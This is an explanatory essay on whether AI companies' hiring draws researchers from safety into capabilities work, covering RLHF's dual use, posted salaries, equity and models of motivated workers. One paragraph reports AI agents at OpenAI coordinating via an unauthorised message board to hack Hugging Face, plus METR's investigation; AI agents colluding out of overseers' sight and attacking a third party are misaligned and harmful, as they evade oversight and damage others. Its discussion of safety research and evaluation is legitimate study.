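# Does competitive hiring pull AI researchers from safety work into capabilities work?

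## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Safety work is research or engineering whose main aim is to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended, or to detect and limit the harm they could do. It includes alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main aim is to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. The two require overlapping skills that few people have. AI companies compete hard to hire these people, and some observers fear that the competition draws people from safety work into capabilities work.

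*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job posting from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a safety job. The person hired might train a language model to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques, in order to test them, or build tools that measure how well new jailbreaks work (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* describes a capabilities job. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, on a vast body of text. The engineer traces hardware faults, shortens each training step, runs experiments to improve the model's performance, and answers calls on evenings and weekends when a launch goes wrong.

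Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier companies"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, employ people in both safety and capabilities work. Safety researchers can also work for nonprofits or governments. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems and investigates incidents, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Some governments run institutes that test models. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on how companies should check their systems, lists the British and American institutes, along with METR, as outsiders who should get access before release. Universities employ both safety and capabilities researchers, though much academic machine learning has little to do with training frontier models.

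*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) leaves less labour for safety research. Developers have a reason to put most of their labour, human and AI, into raising capabilities and fending off rivals. The paper also argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety research. Only the point about labour bears on hiring, and it is an argument from incentives, with no count of people. The incentive could exist and still move very few researchers, so testing the claim requires looking at their careers.

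### Four routes

Hiring could weaken safety work in four ways, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The simplest version of the claim is switching, where an established safety researcher takes a capabilities job. The evidence for it would be a list of people with a record in safety research, a count of those whose next job was in capabilities, and some sign that an offer drew them there. The last is needed because people also leave after a quarrel with management, or because they have changed their minds about the risks, and a company that hires them afterwards did not cause the loss. If most people who leave a safety team join another safety organisation, that counts against switching, even if their resignations were very public.

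Diversion at entry is the loss of people who would have gone into safety work but took a capabilities job first. They are not counted as leaving safety work because they never started it. *Anonymous advice*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collects 11 experts' answers on whether people worried about AI should take capabilities jobs. Such jobs are tempting because they are many of the available ways to learn enough about AI. One expert recommends them to people early in their careers, because the skills a junior gains probably do more good than a junior's contribution does harm. The same expert warns against settling in, collecting promotions and "never quite getting around" to safety. Another imagines a newcomer who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends there, comes to appreciate the systems, and ends up agreeing that the risk is overblown without ever hearing an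 argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

These are impressions and forecasts. To test them, a researcher would have to track people who meant to do safety work, such as applicants to MATS, a large mentored fellowship programme that trains people for AI safety research, and check where they were working some years later. If many had taken first jobs in capabilities and were still there, that would support the diversion claim. If most of those who started in capabilities had moved to safety after two or three years, their early jobs would look more like an apprenticeship.

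A company can also reassign people it hired for safety. They don't change employer, so their public career profiles may not show the move. The visible form is absorption, in which a company ends a separate safety team and moves its people and tasks into research, product or policy departments, as OpenAI has done with some of its teams. Absorption alone is weak evidence, so we need to compare how the same people spent their time before and after it. It supports the claim if a researcher hired to study deception in models now tunes a shopping assistant, but counts against the claim if the researcher still studies deception under a different department head. The expert who recommends early jobs at AI companies thinks people there can also shift their role towards safety projects a reasonable fraction of the time.

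The credential effect is the value of safety experience as proof of ability to an employer who does not want the safety work itself. If it exists, capabilities teams would hire people with safety research experience more readily than equally skilled people without it. If this hiring premium disappeared when comparing people of equal engineering skill, the safety experience would be incidental. Anthropic's pretraining posting is weak evidence against a direct premium. It lists experience in areas such as training large models and distributed systems, but not safety research. The evidence is weak because a good safety paper also shows that its author can run experiments on large models.

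A single loss can involve more than one route. For example, a graduate who completes a safety fellowship and goes straight to a pretraining team is a case of diversion at entry and perhaps also of the credential effect, but a total of losses should count that graduate only once.

### Gross flow and net flow

Suppose that in one year 10 people leave safety work for capabilities work, 4 people move the other way, and 30 newcomers join safety work from universities or other fields. Gross flow is the number of people moving in one direction, so the gross flow from safety to capabilities is 10 and the gross flow back is 4. Net flow is the difference between them, which is 6 people from safety to capabilities. Safety work still grows by 4 + 30 − 10 = 24 people.

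A journalist who profiles the 10 leavers and a fellowship director who points to the extra 24 are both describing that year correctly, but they will be arguing about different claims. The claim that hiring pulls people across concerns the 6, while the claim that safety work is shrinking concerns the 24. Hiring could pull people across even if safety work is not shrinking.

The size of the field matters too. Ten departures would be a tenth of a field of 100 researchers, but would look like ordinary turnover in a field of 1,000. Lists of well-known departures don't include the size of the field. Suppose a year began with 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers, and ended with 124 and 1,500. Safety work would have grown by about a quarter, but someone who cares about the balance between the two would still call it a bad year for safety, because the ratio of capabilities to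 safety researchers would have risen from 10 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

Headcounts also give everyone equal weight. If the 10 people who left each had eight years of experience in safety research and the 30 who joined each had one, safety research lost 80 years of experience and gained 30.

These figures don't capture diversion at entry. If 45 people would have joined safety work that year but 15 of them took capabilities jobs instead, the observed numbers would still be 10, 4 and 30, but safety work would have lost 21 people to competition rather than the net 6. It is just as possible that the net flow overstates the loss, because some of the 30 may have heard of AI safety only because the frontier companies made AI famous, or may have come because those companies were offering safety jobs. Measuring the true effect would require knowing how many people would have joined in a world with less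 competition, which nobody can observe.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

This counting requires someone to be able to tell a safety job from a capabilities job. The hardest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers developed and that helped turn language models into products. It is the standard example of dual-use research, which makes a system safer and also more capable or easier to sell.

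Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and shifting it towards whatever scored well. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for the score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A simple formula for success may produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the cook wants. They linked this difficulty to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, which were part of their motive for the work.

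Their solution was to learn the score from people. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and picked the one they preferred. A separate network, the reward model, learned to score clips so as to predict those choices. The rule connecting scores to choices was

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where $r_A$ is the total score the reward model gives clip A. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. When people's choices differ from the predictions, training adjusts the scores. The agent meanwhile practises against the reward model, which can score far more behaviour than any person could watch. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

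Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried the idea over to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large language model. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, contractors ranked them, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
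3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards answers that scored higher.

The resulting models, InstructGPT, were safer in several respects. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, they made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, they produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. They were also much more pleasant to use. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

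The two kinds of improvement came together because they had the same cause. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it continued the prompt as a multiple-choice question with four options, while InstructGPT explained the list. GPT-3's response was both a small case of a system pursuing the wrong objective, which concerns alignment researchers, and a product defect, which concerns customers. Fixing it also took far less computing than pretraining. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

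A more obedient model can still be harmful. When the researchers told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

Knowing that a researcher left alignment theory to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at a frontier company isn't enough to tell whether they left safety work. In 2017 most people would have called RLHF safety work, but today it could as easily be routine product improvement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, credits it with enabling the success of ChatGPT and describes it as now one part of post-training, the stages after pretraining that make a model useful.

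### Is all safety work capabilities work?

Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, takes the broadest view of the overlap between safety and capabilities work. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". He argues that RLHF made AI better at doing what users wanted, which attracted more users and increased demand for more capable models. The only way Kidd can imagine to do safety research without this effect is in a sealed laboratory with enormous resources and a perfectly loyal staff, which keeps its results secret until the end.

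Kidd is less sure that the effect was a mistake. Asked in effect whether RLHF sped up capabilities unnecessarily, he put it at "50-50", reasoning that the idea was in circulation and someone else would soon have developed it. He also doubts that a delay of a year or two would have led to much extra safety research, because the field was so small before ChatGPT.

In *Defining alignment research*, Richard Ngo (2024) gives a more general reason for the overlap. He argues that research is very hard to sort by its consequences because good research tends to make unexpected connections. Methods for supervising AI systems can catch misbehaviour, but they can also produce better training data. Tools for inspecting the inside of a model can help people steer it towards more capable behaviour. Researchers also disagree about which consequences are good. One expert who wrote for 80,000 Hours finds the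 distinction between safety and capabilities work too fuzzy to guide most individual decisions. Another accepts that much of the most promising alignment work advances capabilities, but holds that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident.

All this is persuasive about where results end up, but it does much less to show that the jobs are alike. If Kidd's sentence were a rule for sorting jobs, everyone in safety would already be doing capabilities work, so nobody could leave one for the other. Kidd himself does not use it that way, since he still distinguishes safety research that advances capabilities unnecessarily from other safety research.

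*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes alignment research from mainstream AI research by what a researcher has to demonstrate. Mainstream researchers show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what nobody can make it do, even by pushing hard. For that purpose, a score of 99.9% on a test is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. This criterion is attractive because one can apply it to existing work without forecasting who will use the results. Its result for RLHF is uncomfortable, though, because much of the case for InstructGPT rested on how often people preferred its answers. That is an average, so the work looks like mainstream research even though OpenAI's alignment team produced it.

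Ngo reaches a similar conclusion using a spectrum. It runs from scaling, the engineering of bigger training runs to improve average performance, to work that focuses on the worst case and tries to understand how the system thinks. RLHF falls somewhere in between.

Some jobs are almost entirely safety work. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that lasted several days. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days to independently assess how the agents had behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies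 to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated to find out what drove the agents and how training and deployment led to it. Such an investigation might also help a company make its agents more reliable at paid work, but nobody would commission one for that purpose.

Dangerous-capability tests are a slightly harder case. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says they examine what a model can enable a particular actor, or the model itself, to accomplish. Their aim is plainly protective, but the forum post *What's the deal with evals* objects that every new test also gives companies another score to raise. In another forum discussion, *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, one contributor says published tests help society see how fast AI is moving and give the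 companies no significant advantage. Another, who has worked on a test of hazardous knowledge, would hate to see anyone use it to make a model better at designing bioweapons.

The objection is stronger for some tests than for others. A company has little commercial reason to raise its model's score on a bioweapons test, so building one is about as clearly safety work as investigating incidents is. It has a strong commercial reason to raise the score on long software tasks done without help. Regulators can treat a high score on those tasks as a warning, but companies can also use the tests as targets for a product they want to sell, so whether building them is safety work depends a good deal on who is paying for it and why.

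### A rule for classifying moves

A workable general rule is to classify a move by what the employer is paying for, meaning the main aim of the new job when the person takes it. The move counts as safety, capabilities, or mixed if both aims are central. The classification does not depend on the person's private motives or on the eventual effects of the research, which nobody can know at the time.

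Whether a researcher does safety work depends on their team's work rather than their employer's reputation. One of the experts in the 80,000 Hours collection advises looking at the team, because some organisations with a bad reputation for capabilities work have teams that care about alignment, while some that talk a lot about safety have large teams accelerating capabilities. By this standard, a researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a frontier company's safety team has changed employers but stayed in safety work.

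The duties listed in a posting are a better guide to a job's aim than the language around them. Anthropic's pretraining posting describes the work as shaping the company's mission to build safe and beneficial AI, but the duties are to make training faster and models better, so the job is capabilities work. The Alignment Science job is safety work, even though one of its topics, building AI that speeds up alignment research, could also advance capabilities. Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* job mixes the two. The scientist develops new reward models for RLHF and looks for ways to stop models gaming them, with the goal of improvements "in both model capabilities and safety". Experience with debate and other methods of supervising AI that came out of safety research is also welcome. Someone with a safety background could take this job and feel that they were still in the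 field, while a critic could count them as having left.

How one classifies these mixed jobs can change the answer. Say that of the 10 people who left safety work in the invented year, 5 went to pretraining teams and 5 to jobs like the one on reward models. The net flow is still 6 if mixed jobs count as capabilities work, but only 1 if they count as safety work, because then 5 people left and 4 came in. Anyone who reports a single figure has chosen between these counts, knowingly or not, so it is better to give both.

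Some moves fit none of the three categories. Ngo points out that most machine learning research is applications research, which improves performance in a narrow domain and does little for general-purpose AI. A safety researcher who goes to build software for reading X-rays leaves safety work without adding to capabilities work. Sometimes public records show only a company and a title such as "member of technical staff", which can mean either a pretraining engineer or an alignment researcher. Those moves should be counted as unknown, and frontier companies may have many of them.

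## Do capabilities jobs pay better than safety jobs?

Pay differences between safety and capabilities jobs at the same company are easy to confuse with pay differences between nonprofits and frontier companies. Someone who leaves a safety nonprofit for Anthropic's pretraining team may get a large raise. But if Anthropic's alignment team would have paid about the same, the raise came from joining a company, and the person could have had it without leaving safety work.

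Ryan Kidd of MATS said on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that people take a pay penalty for working at a nonprofit but not for working on safety. At the frontier companies, he said, there is "no tax at all" on safety work. He put a junior software engineer's pay there at around $350,000, and recalled a going rate of about $370,000 a couple of years earlier for someone joining off the street. He would bet that mid-level and senior staff make over $1 million, even on safety teams. Among safety nonprofits, he believed METR was offering over $300,000 for most roles. He put research scientists' pay at FAR AI at something like $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought FAR AI might have raised it recently.

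These estimates come from one person, Kidd, who runs a programme whose graduates take these jobs. He probably hears about many offers, but he said he had no private data on pay on the companies' safety teams. He also did not always specify whether he meant salary alone or salary plus stock, which matters a great deal for the comparison with nonprofits.

### Safety and capabilities jobs at the same company

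Job postings are a better test, because OpenAI and Anthropic list a salary range for each role. OpenAI's safety jobs include *Researcher, Alignment*, which involves designing experiments on whether models follow human intent, and *Researcher, Alignment Science*, which involves training models to admit their mistakes. Reasonable counterparts among OpenAI's capabilities jobs are *Researcher, Training*, which involves designing new architectures for the flagship models, and *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, which involves improving the models that go into ChatGPT.

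OpenAI posted two other jobs within a week of each other in April, *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026). In August it also sought an alignment researcher to work on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, and its "personal AGI" team sought someone for post-training.

Anthropic advertised its Alignment Science job, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), in January and again in June. The natural comparison is with the pretraining jobs it advertised in the same two months, *Research Engineer, Pre-training* and *Research Engineer, Pretraining*.

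The table gives annual salaries in US dollars, excluding stock and bonuses. The last column shows how much higher the midpoint of the capabilities range is than the midpoint of the safety range.

| Date | Safety job | Capabilities job | Difference at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic, alignment: $315,000–$340,000 | Anthropic, pretraining: $340,000–$425,000 | $55,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI, misalignment: $295,000–$445,000 | OpenAI, agent post-training: $295,000–$445,000 | none |
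| June 2026 | Anthropic, alignment: $350,000–$500,000 | Anthropic, pretraining: $350,000–$850,000 | $175,000 |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, alignment science: $250,000–$445,000 | OpenAI, post-training: $295,000–$555,000 | $77,500 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, monitoring of reasoning: $250,000–$445,000 | OpenAI, personal AGI: $380,000–$500,000 | $92,500 |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, alignment: $295,000–$500,000 | OpenAI, training: $300,000–$600,000 | $52,500 |

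The capabilities job has the higher salary midpoint in five of the six pairs, and the safety job in none, so "no tax at all" looks too strong. That claim is closer to the truth for people starting out, because the salary ranges differ less at the bottom than at the top, and in three of the pairs they begin within $5,000 of each other.

Much of the pay difference seems specific to pretraining rather than common to all capabilities work. In May, Anthropic offered the same $350,000 to $850,000 for a second pretraining job, *Research Engineer* on the Pretraining Scaling team. But a listing that month on the jobs site Jobera gave $350,000 to $500,000 for an Anthropic job researching tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, and in July Anthropic (2026) offered the same range for a post-training job. That is also the range for alignment. OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), a job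 building better pretraining data, starts at $445,000, which is the top of several of the safety ranges. Working near pretraining does not seem to be enough to get this pay, since OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher in pretraining safety.

A researcher wouldn't necessarily earn more by switching to a team with a higher maximum salary. The top of a range may be meant for someone more senior than the other team is looking for, and the requirements differ. Anthropic lists a master's degree or doctorate among the qualifications for pretraining but not for alignment. OpenAI's training team would like people who have already contributed to major training runs, experience that few people outside the frontier companies can have. An alignment researcher without it might transfer to pretraining and start well below $850,000. Some of the pay gap is therefore probably a premium for scarce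 experience, though job postings can't show how much.

The salary ranges also change quickly. Anthropic's maximum salary for alignment jobs rose from $340,000 in January to $500,000 in a posting dated March 6, and its maximum for pretraining jobs doubled between January and May. Comparing January's alignment range with June's pretraining range would show a gap of $510,000 at the top, but the actual gap in June was $350,000. These figures cover only two companies, and Google DeepMind and Meta may pay differently.

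### The nonprofit pay gap

At METR, the salary gap between nonprofits and frontier companies for similar work has almost disappeared. In August 2026, METR was offering $286,000 to $503,000 in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a listing for a job running tests on frontier models and explaining the results. That is nearly the same as OpenAI's November range for alignment. On its *Careers* page, METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", and the ranges support that claim.

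Kidd's figure of over $300,000 for most METR roles is also about right, though slightly above the bottom of the posted ranges. In June, METR (2026) advertised a salary of $285,548 to $428,581 for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience. In March, it advertised a *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role paying $250,000 to $450,000. Kidd also guessed that METR probably pays over $1 million for some roles. No posted range comes near that, although METR told "very experienced and exceptional" researchers that it might pay much more than the stated range.

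METR has had to raise its offers to reach this level. In 2024 its range for research engineers started at $180,000, about $100,000 below the start of its technical ranges in summer 2026. It still can't hire as many people as it wants. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider article, reports METR's founder Beth Barnes as saying that she would ideally make the team of 35 many times larger, and that METR can raise the money but is limited by the supply of talent. The shortage could mean that a matching salary doesn't make up for the stock a company would offer, or that very few people can do the work.

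FAR AI pays much less, if Kidd's figures still hold. A research scientist there earning $170,000, the top of the range he gave, would have made a little over half of the bottom of Anthropic's alignment range that month. Kidd also said that MATS pays nowhere near as much as METR. The nonprofit salary gap therefore varies too widely for an average to be useful, from roughly nothing at METR to about $145,000 or more at FAR AI.

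Pay may depend more on whether an employer has rich backers than on whether it is a nonprofit. Kidd said people at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that does capabilities research, still make a lot of money, though he gave no figure. Testing whether nonprofits pay less for safety work in particular would require comparing organisations like FAR AI with nonprofits like the Allen Institute, because comparing FAR AI with OpenAI changes both the kind of employer and the kind of work.

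### How equity widens the gap

METR describes its pay, on its general application form, as competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco area "excluding equity". This is a large exclusion. Frontier companies give their staff equity, a share in the ownership of the company, on top of salary, and a nonprofit like METR has no equity to give.

Suppose two safety researchers each earn a salary of $400,000. One works at a nonprofit. The other works at a company that also grants her stock worth $800,000 on the day she starts. The stock vests over four years, meaning that a quarter of the shares become hers at the end of each year that she stays. If she keeps them all, her total over the four years, before tax, is

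$$T = 4 \times \$400{,}000 + \$800{,}000 \times m$$

where $m$ is the share price at the end divided by the share price at the start. The researcher at the nonprofit gets only the first term, $1.6 million.

| Share price after four years | Company researcher's total | Nonprofit researcher's total |
|---|---|---|
| Half the starting price | $2.0 million | $1.6 million |
| Unchanged | $2.4 million | $1.6 million |
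| Doubled | $3.2 million | $1.6 million |
| Four times the starting price | $4.8 million | $1.6 million |

The grant size is invented because OpenAI and Anthropic don't list it in their postings, but the pattern holds for any grant. Two people with identical salaries can end up with very different pay, and the company researcher is still ahead even if the share price halves. METR's benefits can't close a gap like this. It matches retirement contributions up to 8% of salary, which could be worth at most $32,000 a year on a $400,000 salary, while the stock in the example is worth $200,000 a year before any growth. Four years of FAR AI's $170,000 salary come to $680,000, less than the original value of the grant alone.

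Equity creates no pay gap between safety and capabilities staff if both get the same grant. If their grants differ, the gap grows in proportion to the share price. Suppose a safety researcher gets stock worth $800,000 and a pretraining researcher who starts the same day gets $1.2 million. The gap is $400,000 at first and $800,000 if the share price doubles.

Vesting also makes leaving the company more expensive than changing teams. If the safety researcher leaves for METR after two years, she gives up half her shares, worth $400,000 at the original price or $800,000 if the price has doubled by then. If she moves to the company's pretraining team, her shares normally keep vesting. A researcher who is unhappy on a safety team therefore has a financial reason to look for another job inside the company before looking at a nonprofit.

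Much of this wealth is hard to spend until a company goes public, because staff can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, at a price that a few investors have agreed to. Anthropic filed in 2026 to go public. A listing would let staff sell their shares, typically after a waiting period of some months. It would also give the shares a daily market price, so anyone could look up the $m$ in the formula.

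The prospect of a listing makes Anthropic's equity more attractive compared with a nonprofit's salary, but it helps early staff much more than recent hires. Staff who joined years ago hold shares granted at a far lower price, while someone who joins near the listing gets a grant at close to the current price and will gain only if the shares rise further. A listing could also help nonprofits recruit, because a researcher who has sold $5 million of stock can afford to work for METR, or even for FAR AI. Anthropic also offers to match some of its staff's donations of equity, so part of the money could pay for safety work elsewhere.

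### What posted ranges leave out

Stock is the largest omission from the posted figures, but base salary is negotiable too. OpenAI tells applicants that base salary depends on location, knowledge, skills and experience, and that eligible staff also get performance bonuses. Location alone can change the range. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) had a range of only £250,000 to £270,000. Job boards also sometimes misreport the figures. One listed Anthropic's June alignment posting at $350,000 in the heading, although the text underneath gave a range up to $500,000.

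For the most sought-after researchers, the posted salary is mainly a starting point for negotiation. The investor Sarah Guo noticed that some people now negotiate AI researchers' pay for a fee, "like agents for athletes", and Konrad, a journalist at Upstarts Media, then spoke to specialists in such negotiations. The highest salary in any of the postings above is $850,000, but the Financial Times reported in 2025 that typical packages for top AI engineers were between $3 million and $7 million a year, and that some were above $10 million.

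Negotiated offers depend on who else is bidding. If rivals compete harder for people who can run large training runs than for people who can test models for deception, real pay will differ by more than the posted ranges do. The pay ceilings for pretraining jobs suggest that they do. But if companies bid just as hard for the best alignment researchers, as Kidd's guess of over $1 million would imply, the true gap could be smaller than it appears in the table. Settling this would require comparing actual offers to people with similar experience, which companies keep private.

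### Meta's offers

The largest reported offers of this period came from Meta. In July 2025 it began recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the packages were worth as much as $300 million over four years. They included large cash bonuses and compensation for the equity that researchers would forfeit by leaving, which removed the incentive to stay until that equity vested. Rivals responded by hiring from Meta and from each other, which pushed pay up further.

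The $75 million-a-year package is 150 times the top of OpenAI's salary range for alignment researchers, but it was the extreme case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had promised sign-on bonuses of $100 million to some of the most prominent engineers, but he was trying to keep his own staff at the time and had reason to slant his account of Meta's approach. Reported offers also may not have been accepted. The Financial Times range of $3 million to $7 million is a better guide to what a leading researcher could expect.

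High pay for AI researchers is less surprising given how much the companies spend on AI overall. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, put the combined spending of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on building AI tools at $380 billion in 2025, with $650 billion expected in 2026. A researcher who can make $10 billion of computing 3% more productive is worth $300 million to the company. This reasoning favours capabilities researchers. A safety researcher may prevent a disaster that would have cost the company far more, but nobody can show afterwards that the money was saved, and much of the harm would have fallen on people outside the company.

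Sanders and Schneier describe the clearest case of such an offer going to a capabilities researcher. Meta reportedly offered $250 million to someone who had co-founded a start-up that trains AI agents to use computers. Meta also hired Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini at OpenAI, to set its new lab's research agenda. None of these accounts identifies anyone who got an offer on this scale to do safety work.

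Most of the recipients are anonymous, so the lack of known safety researchers among them doesn't prove there were none. It does fit the lab's purpose, which was to build superintelligence. A few of the recruits from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could have been safety researchers who accepted these packages to do capabilities work. Such cases would matter most for the claim about hiring, but the anonymity hides them, and the size of the offers alone would not reveal them.

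## How far does pay move researchers who care about the purpose of their work?

A researcher who cares about safety may turn down a much higher salary to keep working on it, so we can't tell from the size of a pay gap how many people will change jobs because of it. Economists analyse choices like this with a model named after A. D. Roy, who asked whether the best hunters would hunt and the best fishermen would fish if workers chose between the two jobs based on earnings. Later versions add the value a person puts on the work itself, so each person takes the job where pay plus that value is highest.

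### Who leaves when the gap widens

Let $w_S$ be what a researcher would earn in safety work and $w_C$ what she would earn in capabilities work. Let $m$ be the most pay she would give up each year to do safety work instead of capabilities work. She stays in safety if

$$w_S + m \geq w_C$$

or, put another way, if $m$ is at least as large as the pay gap, $g = w_C - w_S$.

The value of $m$ differs from person to person. Here are 100 invented safety researchers, with their response to a small gap and a large one:

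| Researchers | $m$ per year | Gap of $100,000 | Gap of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $50,000 | leave | leave |
| 25 | $150,000 | stay | leave |
| 25 | $300,000 | stay | leave |
| 20 | $600,000 | stay | stay |
| 10 | $2,000,000 | stay | stay |

When the gap grows from $100,000 to $500,000, the share leaving rises from 20% to 70%. The average $m$ was about $440,000 for the original 100, but it is about $1.07 million for the 30 who remain. The average rose because people who cared less about the work, or needed the money more, left, not because anyone became more committed. Anyone who interviewed only the remaining 30 would wrongly conclude that money hardly matters to safety researchers in general, because the sample would exclude the 70 who left for higher pay.

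The effect of a raise depends on how many people have an $m$ between the old gap and the new one, so the average $m$ isn't enough to predict these departures. If all 100 researchers had an $m$ of $440,000, nobody would leave at a gap of $100,000 and everybody would leave at $500,000.

The table also uses the same pay gap for everyone, which is unrealistic because companies offer the most to the people they think are best. A researcher with an $m$ of $600,000 will leave if someone offers her an extra $1 million a year, while a colleague with an $m$ of $50,000 and no outside offers stays. So the researchers who remain may be the most committed or may just not have had other offers.

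Most safety researchers also have the option of a safety job at a frontier company. Suppose a nonprofit pays $300,000, a company's safety team pays $500,000 and its capabilities team pays $600,000. A researcher with an $m$ of $150,000 who values safety work equally at either employer would value the three jobs at $450,000, $650,000 and $600,000, so she would move to the company's safety team. If she could choose only between the nonprofit and the capabilities team, the $300,000 pay gap would be enough to draw her out of safety work. With all three jobs available, whether she leaves safety work depends on the $100,000 gap between the company's two teams. The posted salaries compared earlier suggest that this gap is often modest, at least before equity and private negotiation.

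### Evidence on what people give up

Nobody seems to have measured $m$ for AI safety researchers, so the evidence comes from other workers. Comparing salaries across people can hide how much pay scientists give up for freedom, because a brilliant scientist may have both a higher salary and more freedom than a mediocre one.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) avoids this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person, which removes differences in ability. Scientists often receive several offers before accepting a post, and Stern compared those made to postdoctoral biologists by employers that varied in how far they let researchers take part in open science, for example by publishing. Scientists who enjoy open science might accept less pay to do it, but a company might also pay more to staff who take part, because they get early access to discoveries that it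 can sell. Stern found that offers allowing more open science paid less, but only when he compared offers to the same person.

The amount of pay researchers would sacrifice varies a good deal. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that did or did not allow them to publish. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay. Abler and better-trained scientists wanted more compensation, as did those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge, compared with those who valued it mainly as a help in the job market. If safety researchers are similar, someone who sees a safety paper as a contribution to solving the problem has a higher $m$ than someone who sees it as a line on a CV, even if their publication records are identical. However, the survey asked about hypothetical jobs, and people facing a real offer may choose differently.

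Publishing is also a personal and professional benefit, which is some distance from a moral aim. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), deal with aims more directly, but their paper is pure theory and so has no sample or measured effect. In their model, some workers get a benefit beyond money if a project succeeds, provided they believe in the employer's mission. Such workers try harder for a given bonus, so an employer whose mission they share can pay them less. When workers are scarce and profit-seeking employers are productive enough to set the going rate, the result is

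$$b_{\text{mission}} = b_{\text{market}} - \theta$$

where $b$ is the bonus for success and $\theta$ is the money value of the worker's motivation.

Suppose $\theta$ is $50,000. If the market bonus is $200,000, the mission employer can pay $150,000, a discount of 25%. If the market bonus doubles to $400,000, the mission employer has to pay $350,000, a discount of only 12.5%. Motivation still lowers the bonus by $50,000, but that is a smaller share of the market bonus. This could be why METR has had to raise its salaries so much, even though its staff presumably care about its work as much as they did in 2024. In the same model, if profit-seeking employers have more applicants than jobs, their productivity no longer affects what the mission employer pays. AI hiring has been much closer to the opposite case, where employers compete for scarce researchers.

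Besley and Ghatak also discuss why a motivated worker doesn't just take the better-paid job and donate the difference. Donors can't fully control how an organisation uses their money, and many people want to take part in the work themselves. But these reasons matter more to some people than to others. If capabilities work paid $500,000 a year more, a researcher could switch to it, give $250,000 a year to safety organisations and still be $250,000 better off before tax. If she thinks the donation does nearly as much good as her own research, and isn't worried about the harm her new work might do, her $m$ could be low even though she cares a great deal about safety.

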